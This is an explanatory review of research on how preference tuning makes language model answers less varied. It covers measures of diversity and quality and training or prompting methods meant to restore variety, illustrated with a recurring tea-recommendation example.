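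The earlier finding that models became worse at taking the other side when told to comes from a strict test. A question counted as a success only if a model followed the instruction for both sides, so a model that always took the same side would score zero despite following half of its instructions. When the models failed, they gave the trained side's answer whichever side they were told to take. DPO and RLHF both produced this decline, which was steeper when the KL penalty was weaker. SFT produced it too, so the experiment shows an effect of one-sided training in general, not preference tuning in particular.

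The researchers tested whether the models were refusing or could not tell which answer fit. They described one side's values and asked the models which of the two answers expressed them. The models became worse at this at about the same rate, so Dierking and colleagues link most failures to the models no longer recognizing which answer fits, rather than to refusal.

By the end of SFT, Llama scored close to zero on both following and recognising. Random guessing would succeed on about a quarter of the questions, since each requires two correct choices. A score near zero means that the model kept choosing the trained side's answer even when the researchers had only asked what the answer meant. This looks more like a habit spreading to a new kind of question than lost knowledge. Some of the models could also still argue for the other side in their own words after they had stopped choosing its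 answers, though this ability declined later.

Dierking and colleagues reversed the damage by briefly training the fully trained Llama models on recognition questions covering both sides, with no instructions to adopt either. Scores for both recognising and following rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and the models largely kept their trained default. The recognition questions and the instructions had similar wording, so some of the recovery may come from practice with the format. Nobody has tried this on a chatbot that learned its default from ordinary preference data.

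## How much of the lost variety was worth keeping

Several researchers argue that measured losses of diversity overstate the harm, because some of the lost answers were bad. Suppose a base model answers the tea question sixteen times. It recommends five different teas, but three of the answers say to boil the leaves for an hour and two turn into lists of questions about coffee. A chatbot that no longer gives those five bad answers scores lower on most measures of diversity, but users don't miss them. The argument is strongest for tasks where a program can check the answers, and weaker for questions of taste.

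### Variety that came from mistakes

Karouzos and colleagues separated mistakes from other kinds of variety using six tests that a program can mark. Three are in mathematics, two (MBPP and HumanEval) are in programming, and IFEval checks whether an answer follows instructions about its format. For each question, they measured how much all 16 answers differed in meaning, then how much the correct ones differed if there were at least two. If training had removed only mistakes, the correct answers would be as varied after training as before.

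The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. The fourth column divides the drop among correct answers by the drop among all answers, and the last column gives the shares that Karouzos and colleagues report.

| Test | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the drop that remains | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
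| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% across the mathematics tests |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The two sets of shares differ, most of all for MBPP, perhaps because Karouzos and colleagues averaged over models or questions differently. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but in both sets most of the loss on IFEval was unrelated to mistakes, while nearly all of the loss on HumanEval was related to them.

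The comparison also has a bias that is hard to remove. A question counts towards the score for correct answers only if the model got it right at least twice, and a weak model manages that mainly on easy questions. The base model got 23% of its geometry answers right, compared with 43% for the finished Instruct model, so the two scores are partly based on different questions.

Answers with similar meanings can also use different methods. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much correct programs differed in structure, using the share of parts that two programs didn't have in common. On MBPP this share fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in the Instruct model, but on HumanEval it stayed at 0.59.

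Variety can be useful even among mistakes. If a model solves the same problem 16 times and the user takes the most common answer, that answer is more likely to be right when the wrong ones differ from one another. On GSM8K, this method raised the base model's score from 56% to 80%. The finished Think model gained only 0.4 percentage points, but it got 93% right on the first attempt, so few users would want the base model's variety back.

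IFEval is the closest of the six to a question of taste. For example, a user might ask for a tea recommendation in capital letters. Any tea would be correct as long as the answer was in capitals, so checking for correctness removes few recommendations. Without that instruction, the check would remove none, and something else would have to explain all of the lost variety.

A program can't check a story as right or wrong, so Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini compare stories in pairs. It chose stories from the finished Think and Instruct models over the base model's 97.3% of the time, while the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The tuned model is probably better for someone who wants one story, but someone who wants sixteen gets better writing with fewer ideas. The pairwise comparisons don't measure that loss, because a judge that sees only two stories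 at a time can't detect that the same character appears in the other fourteen.

The researchers treat these win rates as supplementary, because language models are imperfect judges of creative writing. None of their 13 models wrote stories that matched both the base model's variety and the tuned models' win rates, so the study can't settle whether better stories have to be more alike.

### Counting only usable answers

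A user who asks for ten ideas and gets eight useless ones has only two to work with, however different the other eight are. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a measure of diversity that gives no credit for useless answers.

> effective diversity = number of different usable answers / number of all answers

Suppose two models each write ten programs. Only two of the base model's programs run, and they do different things, so it scores 0.2. Eight of the tuned model's programs run, and together they do four different things, so it scores 0.4. The tuned model scores higher even though some of its working programs do the same thing as others.

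Shypula and colleagues tested this on 108 programming tasks with no right answer. They took problems from programming competitions and removed the goal, leaving a description of the input and a request for a function that processes it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. They counted a program as usable if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input, and counted two programs as the same if they returned the same results for all the inputs.

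They compared models with the same base model, size and prompt style. Preference-tuned models had higher effective diversity than models with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by 0.77 standard deviations. The difference was much larger for models trained with reinforcement learning, and for DPO alone it was too small to rule out chance. Among working programs only, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more. They had higher effective diversity overall because they wrote many more working programs.

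A second version of the measure compares programs in pairs, which makes it easier to compare models with different numbers of working programs. As defined in the paper, however, it counts a working program and a broken one as different, so a model can score higher for variety by failing some of the time. Five copies of one working program and five broken programs would score 0.56, while ten copies of the working program would score 0.

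For stories, Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate quality and similarity, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and combined the ratings.

> score for two stories = quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

Two mediocre stories with a quality of 0.4 each and a similarity of 0.2 get a combined score of 0.128 for quality and variety. Two good stories with a quality of 0.8 each and a similarity of 0.6 score 0.256, twice as much, although they are half as different from each other. On 100 writing prompts, the preference-tuned models beat the SFT models by 1.54 standard deviations on the combined score. When quality was left out, the preference-tuned models' stories were 2.39 standard deviations less varied than the SFT models' stories.

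The conclusion about stories therefore depends on how much quality should make up for a given amount of similarity. The formula sets that rate by multiplying the two quality ratings, but the study didn't test whether readers would accept less variety in exchange for higher quality. A writer looking for one good premise might accept this more readily than a teacher who needs thirty different ones for a class.

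This argument supports preference tuning only while there are bad answers left to replace. A base model that responds to the tea question with more questions about tea would gain from learning to answer. But suppose a model already recommends six good teas equally often. If further training makes it recommend Assam 97 times in 100, the share of usable answers stays at 100% but effective diversity falls.

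### One answer that contains many

Answers may also become more alike because each one includes points that used to be spread across several. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that this and the removal of bad answers explain much of the apparent loss of variety. The title refers to a shift from different answers expressing different views (distributional pluralism) to a single answer presenting the range of reasonable views (Overton pluralism).

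In one analysis, a language model labelled the stance of each answer to a yes-or-no question as "yes", "no", "both" if it gave both sides, or "other" if it was irrelevant or didn't answer. Suppose a base model is asked sixteen times whether green tea is better than black, and it answers yes eight times and no eight times. A user who asks once reads only one side. If a tuned model gives both sides all sixteen times, the variety between answers almost disappears, but each user learns more.

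The noncommittal answer about tea fits this description well. It gives a reason for choosing each of black, green and herbal tea, where three base-model answers might each have recommended one. This helps a user who wants an overview, but the closing advice to choose "whichever one you enjoy most" adds no further view. A stance label of "both" could apply to an answer that weighs two options and recommends one for people who dislike bitterness, and also to an answer that lists both and stops, although only the first helps the user choose.

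*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes checking such answers in two ways.

> coverage = views in the answer that people hold / all views that people hold
>
> validity = views in the answer that people hold / all views in the answer

Suppose people who know tea would recommend Assam, Darjeeling, sencha, chai or Earl Grey. An answer that lists Assam, sencha, chai and nettle tea, which none of them would recommend, has 60% coverage and 75% validity. An answer that recommends only Assam has 20% coverage and 100% validity. Neither score rewards the chatbot for making a choice, so training it for high coverage could make it list every option more often.

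The scores also depend on whose views are in the list and who judged them reasonable. Grouping views into categories can hide differences. "Black tea" covers two of the five recommendations above, Assam and Darjeeling, or four if Earl Grey and chai count. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) avoids fixed categories by comparing model outputs with individual human responses, which can reveal details missing from the outputs, such as events or relationships in a story.

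One could test whether the tuned model has gathered the base model's views by pooling all sixteen answers from each model. If the base model's answers mentioned nine teas between them and every tuned answer lists the same three, each user sees more options than before, but six teas have disappeared. The similarity scores used in most studies can't detect this loss. Karouzos and colleagues make the same point about their own measures, which show that a model's answers have become more alike but not which perspectives are missing.

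Some requests also don't allow a chatbot to combine several answers in one response. About 90% of the metaphors for time from 43 models compared it to a river. A short metaphor usually has one image, so these weren't combining the river with other images, such as a thief and a weaver. Similarly, one story can't contain sixteen others, and a list of every option doesn't help a user who asked the chatbot to pick one.

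### More variety than people have

Models can also be too varied, which researchers call over-dispersion. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures how often two answers from a model match and compares that with how often two answers from people match.

> collision ratio = chance that two model answers match / chance that two human answers match

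A ratio of 1 means that the model is as varied as people are. A higher ratio means it is too uniform, and a lower one means it is too varied. Suppose 90% of people would recommend Assam and 10% sencha. Two people picked at random would agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. If a model always recommends Assam, two of its answers always match, so its ratio is 1/0.82, or about 1.22. If a model recommends each tea half the time, two of its answers match half the time, so its ratio is 0.5/0.82, or about 0.61. The second model is more varied than people are because it hasn't learned how popular Assam is.

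Skobelev and colleagues explain with a short formula how an inaccurate model can err in either direction. The bias is the model's probability for each answer minus the human share, and for a single model the gap between the two chances of a match is

> gap = sum of squared biases + 2 × sum of (human share × bias)

In the 50–50 example, the biases are −0.4 for Assam and +0.4 for sencha. The first term is 0.32 and the second is −0.64, so the gap is −0.32, which is 0.50 minus 0.82. The first term always pushes towards too much uniformity. The second can outweigh it when the model gives too little probability to the answers people choose most.

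Researchers tested four small models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. On programming problems, they compared the structure of each model's programs with that of programs people had submitted. Both Qwen models' programs were more varied than people's, and both Gemma models' were less varied. The typical ratio of model variety to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64.

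Incorrect programs may explain the Qwen result. The human programs were all accepted solutions, but a model's program only had to be valid Python. Incorrect programs can differ from one another in many more ways than correct ones, so checking for correctness could remove some of the extra variety.

Opinion surveys have no wrong answers of that sort, so they are closer to questions of taste. Skobelev and colleagues used three large surveys of social and political views and asked each model to answer as a member of a particular demographic group. Three of the four models were too uniform on every survey, with typical ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to human variety, at 0.99 to 1.10.

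A ratio near 1 doesn't mean that the model's answers match people's. If 90% of people chose Assam and a model chose sencha 90% of the time, the ratio would be exactly 1. In all three surveys, at least 32% of each model's answers to a typical question would have had to change to match people's, and this was true of all four models, including Qwen3.5-2B.

These results show that models don't inevitably produce too little variety, but they don't show what preference tuning did, because the study tested all four models only after post-training. No one has made the same comparison for recommendations, so we don't know whether a chatbot that keeps recommending Assam is much more uniform in its choices than people who know tea.

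Matching people's variety may not be the right goal for advice. If 30% of people prefer sencha, a chatbot could match that share by recommending sencha to 30% of its users at random, but most of those users would prefer something else. A chatbot that asked whether they like strong tea would serve them better, even if its recommendations were less varied overall.

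## Ways to restore variety and what they cost

Developers can make a chatbot's answers more varied by changing which answers are marked as preferred in the training data or what training rewards. Users can recover some variety by wording their requests differently. Most of these methods are meant to vary the answers to a single question. A method can do that well and still leave the chatbot using the same stock closing across different questions.

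### Choosing a rarer winner

When a model writes its own answers for DPO, the answer with the highest reward is usually the winner and the one with the lowest reward is the loser. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which changes only the choice of pairs. For each prompt, the model writes a pool of answers and a reward model scores them. The winner is the most unusual answer in the top-scoring group, and the loser is the least unusual in the bottom-scoring group. A setting called ρ determines how wide these groups are. At 25%, the top group includes every answer that scores in the top quarter of the range between the lowest and highest scores.

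Suppose a model gives these five answers to the tea question.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Assam, because it's strong | 40% | 10 |
| Whichever one you enjoy most | 30% | 3 |
| Earl Grey, because it's fragrant | 15% | 6 |
| Sencha, because it's light | 10% | 8.5 |
| Any tea, boiled for an hour | 5% | 2 |

The rewards run from 2 to 10, so at 25% the top group starts at 8 and the bottom group ends at 4. Ordinary DPO would train the model to prefer Assam to the boiled tea, which the model seldom suggests anyway. DivPO would train it to prefer sencha to the noncommittal answer, but only because the reward model gave the noncommittal answer a low score. If that answer had scored 9, it would be in the top group, where it would be too common for DivPO to choose as the preferred answer, but DivPO would never use it as the rejected one either.

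Lanchantin and colleagues used the model's probabilities, word frequency or another language model's judgment to decide which answers were unusual. In one test, they asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent a random person with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. They measured diversity as the number of different names, cities or jobs divided by the number of valid answers. Over 10,000 attempts, the average was 24% for the original model, 9% after DPO and 54% after DivPO, with both methods using fresh answers generated during training. A reward model rated the quality of all three about equally. However, the researchers trained and tested the model on that single prompt, so it may have learned to vary only this answer.

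The paper's summary also reports a 74.6% increase in "story diversity" over DPO. That figure comes from lists of five keywords for a story title, and the lists' average reward was 6.4% lower. When the original Llama model expanded the keywords into one-paragraph stories, those based on DivPO's keywords had about 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, and their average reward was about 2% lower. With ρ at 50%, the stories had 30% more distinct words and a 7% lower reward.

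Other researchers change the training signal as well as the preference pairs. According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, Ismayilzada and colleagues added signals for novelty and surprise to DPO.

### Separating variety from the reference model's habits

Slocum and colleagues blame the narrowing on the KL penalty's single weight, β, which controls both the reward for entropy and the pull towards the reference model. Their proposed method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each its own weight.

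> average reward + entropy weight × entropy − β × cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is high when the chatbot gives answers that the reference model considers improbable. If the two weights are equal, the formula is the ordinary objective. If they differ, the best odds for two answers become

> best odds of A against B = (reference odds)^(β / entropy weight) × (share who prefer A / share who prefer B)^(1 / entropy weight)

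In the earlier example of a 55 to 45 split with β at 0.1, ordinary training raised the preferred closing to 88%. It would reach only 73% with an entropy weight of 0.2, and would stay at 55% with a weight of 1, matching the raters' split.

A higher entropy weight also reduces the reference model's influence. If that model already used the preferred closing 90% of the time, ordinary training would raise this to nearly 99%. With an entropy weight of 1 and β still at 0.1, it would fall to about 60%. This would remove much of the inherited bias that Xiao and colleagues object to.

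Slocum and colleagues got the best results from intermediate settings, because quality fell when they weighted entropy too heavily. They suggest that errors in the data may be one reason, since raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they used.

### Rewarding answers for being different

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes variety part of the reward. Its method, Darling, builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. GRPO makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

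Darling uses a classifier to decide which of a model's answers to the same prompt mean the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and training multiplies the usual reward by this score. For example, if two of four answers about tea recommend Assam and the classifier treats those two as the same, each of them differs from two of the other three answers and scores 2/3.

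| Answer | Reward | Diversity score | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assam | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 |
| Assam, in other words | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 |
| Sencha | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Darjeeling | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

The average reward is 0.825, so ordinary GRPO would make Assam more probable and the other teas less so. The average combined reward is 0.675, so Darling would do the opposite. Once Assam became rare, its diversity score would rise and its probability would start to increase again. A useless answer gains little from being rare, because a reward near zero multiplied by a high diversity score is still near zero. Li and colleagues multiplied the two scores because they have different scales, and the larger one could dominate a sum.

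The two Llama models in the table were trained on 10,000 requests from real users, with eight answers to each. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's answers over a standard set on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, and how many different answers each model gave per prompt on NoveltyBench.

| Model | Win rate | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 31.9% | 5.28 |
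| After GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| After DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| After Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| After GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| After Darling | 80.4% | 4.26 |

GRPO improved the smaller model's win rate but removed more than half of its variety. DivPO kept most of the variety but improved quality less than GRPO did. Darling did better than DivPO on both quality and variety. Three researchers worked on both DivPO and Darling, so the Darling team at least knew how to run DivPO.

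These results suggest that variety and quality need not conflict, but language models made all the quality judgments. In a creative writing test judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the smaller Darling model did especially well on originality and avoiding clichés compared with models that had similar overall ratings. That is encouraging, though a judge's rating for clichés is less informative than a count of repeated phrases. The diversity score can also miss repeated phrasing, since eight answers that recommended eight different teas could earn the full score even if they all ended with "whichever one you enjoy most".

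### Switching variety on and off

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes a method called MoDA, which trains one model to give varied answers only when the prompt calls for them, since some questions, such as when Einstein was born, should get the same answer every time. During training, the model answers each request under each of six short instructions, such as "You are role 1", that don't describe the role's character. Each answer earns a bonus for differing from the answers given under the other roles. Users or developers include the role instructions when they want variety and leave them out when they want a single ordinary answer.

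An answer must pass a quality test to earn the bonus. The original model first writes five answers to the same prompt, and a reward model scores them.

> minimum score = lowest score + a chosen fraction × (highest score − average score)

If the five scores are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 and the fraction is one half, the minimum is 5, so a new answer that scores 4.5 gets no credit for being unusual. The minimum is higher for prompts that the original model answers well. Extra penalties discourage excessive length, formatting errors and switching to another language, which can all make answers look different without making them more useful.

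MoDA's bonus for an answer depends on how much it differs in meaning from the most similar answer in the group. Five answers that all recommend Assam would get almost no bonus, because each has a near-duplicate. If the bonus used the average distance to all the other answers instead, one very odd answer could raise the scores of all five.

Qwen3-8B trained with MoDA produced 40 different shades in 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", compared with about 18 from the original model. On a wider set of open-ended requests, it scored 0.482 for differences in meaning, compared with 0.274 for DivPO, and its average accuracy on seven general tests was 10.3 percentage points higher than the original model's. The large difference in meaning scores partly reflects what MoDA was trained to increase, since the score and the training reward both use distances between sentence embeddings. The effective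 number of different answers showed a proportionally smaller difference, at 4.4 with MoDA and 2.86 with DivPO.

### Setting a share for each view

Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which, unlike these rewards, lets a developer decide how often each view should appear. The developer sets a target, such as each of two opposing views appearing in half of the answers. A language model labels the view in each answer, and training maximises the reward while keeping each view's share close to the target.

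In theory, the method changes how often each view appears but keeps the same mix of answers within each view that RLHF would produce. Suppose a chatbot trained with RLHF recommends Assam in 90% of its answers and sencha in 10%, and the developer wants 60% and 40%. If the training meets the target exactly, every Assam answer becomes two-thirds as probable as before, and every sencha answer four times as probable. If three-quarters of the sencha answers ended with a stock closing before, that share stays the same.

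In the researchers' tests, the method increased the reward on one pair of opposing values and brought the model's default answers on another pair closer to the target. Someone has to list the views and choose each one's share, which is easier for a two-sided disagreement than for a question about the best novel.

### Raising the temperature

Temperature is the easiest setting to change, because it requires no training. Before choosing each token, the software raises every token's probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature above 1, improbable tokens become more common. However, this has little effect on choices that training has made nearly certain, and it can greatly increase the chance of nonsense.

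Raising the sampling temperature can add little variety while making nonsense much more likely. Suppose the next token decides between two teas, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives Assam 97% and sencha 3%. At 1.4, Assam still gets 92%. Suppose also that each step has 10,000 nonsensical tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million. Their combined probability is 0.01% per token, so about 1% of 100-token answers contain one. At 1.4, it rises to about 1.9% per token, and about 85% of such answers contain at least one. The model then has to continue from the stray token, which may make the rest of the answer worse.

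Slocum and colleagues compare ways to restore variety using two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. After DPO, their model named the doctor Amelia in both printed examples and gave her a sick or elderly father. At a temperature of 1.4, the printed stories had a Dr. Amari and another Amelia, but the second story ended in fragments of code and unrelated words. Soft Preference Learning, with the entropy weight at twice β, produced a Dr. Alanna and a Dr. Emma Hughes in readable sentences, though one story included an unexplained character called Brenden.

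That ratio works like a temperature applied to whole answers. It reduces the differences in probability between them without changing their order, so the answer that training favoured most stays the most probable. Changing the temperature token by token can't guarantee this.

Lanchantin and colleagues also found that the quality of the fictional people their models generated fell sharply at higher temperatures. Adjusting the temperature can still be useful once a model has been trained for variety. When Li and colleagues varied it between 0.2 and 1.2, the Darling models offered better combinations of quality and variety than the original models or those trained with GRPO.

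### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe a spread of opinions much better than it could reproduce one by answering repeatedly. Verbalized sampling, the remedy proposed by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, uses this ability. The user asks for several answers in one reply, each with a probability. For tea, the request might read as follows.

> Suggest five different teas for the morning. Give the probability of each, and sample them at random from all the answers you could give.

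The model might reply with Assam at 0.35, English breakfast at 0.30, Darjeeling at 0.15, sencha at 0.12 and masala chai at 0.08. A person can choose from the list, or a program can draw one tea at random according to the probabilities, which would give sencha about one time in eight. To get less common answers, the user can ask only for those with a probability below 0.10. Lowering this limit increased variety in tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

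Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that a narrowed model gives its most typical response to each request, and that the most typical response to a request for a distribution contains varied answers. Models asked to name a US state kept answering California or Texas. But when the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 for states with probabilities, the average of ten replies was close to how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text.

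In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in meaning as a direct request and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Human ratings rose by 25.7%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited more than smaller models from the same families. These results suggest that the trained model retains much of the variety, but ordinary requests don't bring it out.

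Quality drops when a single reply has to contain too many answers, so the researchers asked for a few at a time and repeated the request. The probabilities may reflect how often each answer appears in the training text, as they did for the US states, rather than how well it suits the user. A tea could get a high probability because people often write about it, even if it's a poor choice for someone who avoids caffeine. And if all five answers end with the same closing, the user has to read it five times.

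Other prompts meant to increase variety may not help. String Seed of Thought has a model use random text to guide its choice. In the *Forty Shades of Blue* comparison, the model produced about 16 shades of blue with this prompt, slightly fewer than without it.

### Banning phrases and names

Some methods target repeated phrases directly. Paech and colleagues built a sampler that detects listed phrases as the model writes, then backs up and makes it choose other words. They also developed a form of preference training that, according to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, is about 90% effective at suppressing the listed tokens and reduces quality by less than 1%. The sampler requires access to the model's token probabilities and the training requires its weights, so ordinary ChatGPT users can't use either.

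Banning one phrase can cause another to take its place. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested this on character names, using 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. They measured repetition by the chance that two characters picked at random share a name. This measure doesn't depend on a list of suspicious names, so it also detects newly overused ones. If a model calls a tenth of its characters Elara, and a ban makes it call a tenth of them Maren instead, the count of Elaras falls to zero but the chance of a shared name stays about the same.

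The real bans led models to repeat other names instead. They also more than halved the share of generated names that appear in civil registries, because models often invented names when their usual ones were banned.

One alternative, speculative naming, has the model write the story with placeholders for the characters' names, then suggest several sets of names with probabilities. A program scores each name by how common it was in the model's earlier stories or in the current series, whichever is higher, and adds up the scores in each set.

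> chance of choosing a set is proportional to its stated probability × exp(−λ × its repetition score)

Suppose a story has one character. The model gives the name Elara a probability of 0.6 and Ruth 0.4, and their repetition scores are 0.10 and 0.01. The program picks Ruth 40% of the time if λ is zero and 80% of the time if λ is 20. It then adds the chosen name to its count, which makes that name a little less likely in later stories.

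With this method, the average chance of a shared name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Between 42% and 69% of the names were in the registries, depending on the language, close to the share without any intervention. Writing with placeholders and suggesting sets of names reduced repetition by 89% without any penalty for common names. Counting past choices brought the total reduction to 95%. The full method needs one more model call than naming the characters in a separate second step.

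The running count is the part most relevant to stock closings because it can show that the last fifty answers ended the same way, whereas verbalized sampling starts afresh with every request. A program would need a classifier to recognise the many wordings of "whichever one you enjoy most", and a company would have to keep the count across conversations, since most users see only a few.

### Contrasts that return in another form

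Sentence patterns are harder to ban than names because the same contrast can be worded in several ways. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examines "rather than" in research papers and seven related constructions, including "instead of", "not X but Y", "X, not Y" and "it's not X, it's Y". A model that could no longer write "Tea isn't a drink, it's a ritual" could easily write "Tea is a ritual, not a drink", which readers would find just as tiresome.

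Searching for the patterns also produces false alarms. In a check of 20 matches for "X, not Y" in papers from 2019, only 7 were real contrasts, partly because the text came from PDF files. In papers from 2026, 15 of 20 matches were real contrasts. A filter that blocked every match would therefore block some ordinary sentences.

A contrast may be the right choice. *Not X, but When* (2026), a paper about the Mandarin form of the construction, therefore uses linguistic accounts of when a correction is appropriate to judge whether the context calls for one. If a user thinks that green and black tea come from different plants, "The difference is in the processing, not the plant" corrects the mistake. A filter that only counts contrasts would remove that sentence along with the formulaic ones.

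### What OpenAI says it has changed

Besides filtering creature words out of its training data, OpenAI has claimed broader improvements in how its models write. In *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (September 2026), the company says it trained these two cheaper models with methods similar to those it used for GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026), the models' answers in technical and coding conversations are slightly shorter, with less jargon, fewer unimportant details and fewer "unusual turns of phrase".

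These are the company's own claims, and the article gives no figures for them. The company also doesn't claim that the answers are more varied, and removing odd expressions could make them easier to read but more alike. At launch, the models weren't available in ChatGPT's ordinary chat, where people are most likely to ask about tea.

An earlier update is closer to the problem of noncommittal answers. DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* reports that on 6 August OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in ChatGPT. OpenAI said the model now answers more directly, adjusts the amount of detail to the question, and corrects users when agreeing with them wouldn't help. A model could do all of this without becoming more varied, since a direct answer, such as a recommendation to drink Assam, can be the same for everyone.

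### Answers that make a choice

Li and colleagues report a test in which a user who wants to buy a leather wallet online asks for one shop, without the reasoning. The original Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" all four times. After Darling training, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, each time with several lines of reasons. The new suggestions were more varied and more specific to wallets, but the model no longer followed the instruction to leave out the reasoning.

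Both versions of the model named a shop, as the request required. The diversity score didn't reward this, because it only measures how much answers differ. Four answers about tea could score high by describing different teas, even if all of them left the decision to the user.

A developer who wants a chatbot to make choices would have to reward it for choosing. The training data could include requests such as "just pick a tea for me", each with a pair of answers in which the one that names a tea and gives a reason is marked as better than the one that leaves the choice open. A reward model could also score the answers, but only if it penalised evasion, and the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose vague answers more often than people did.
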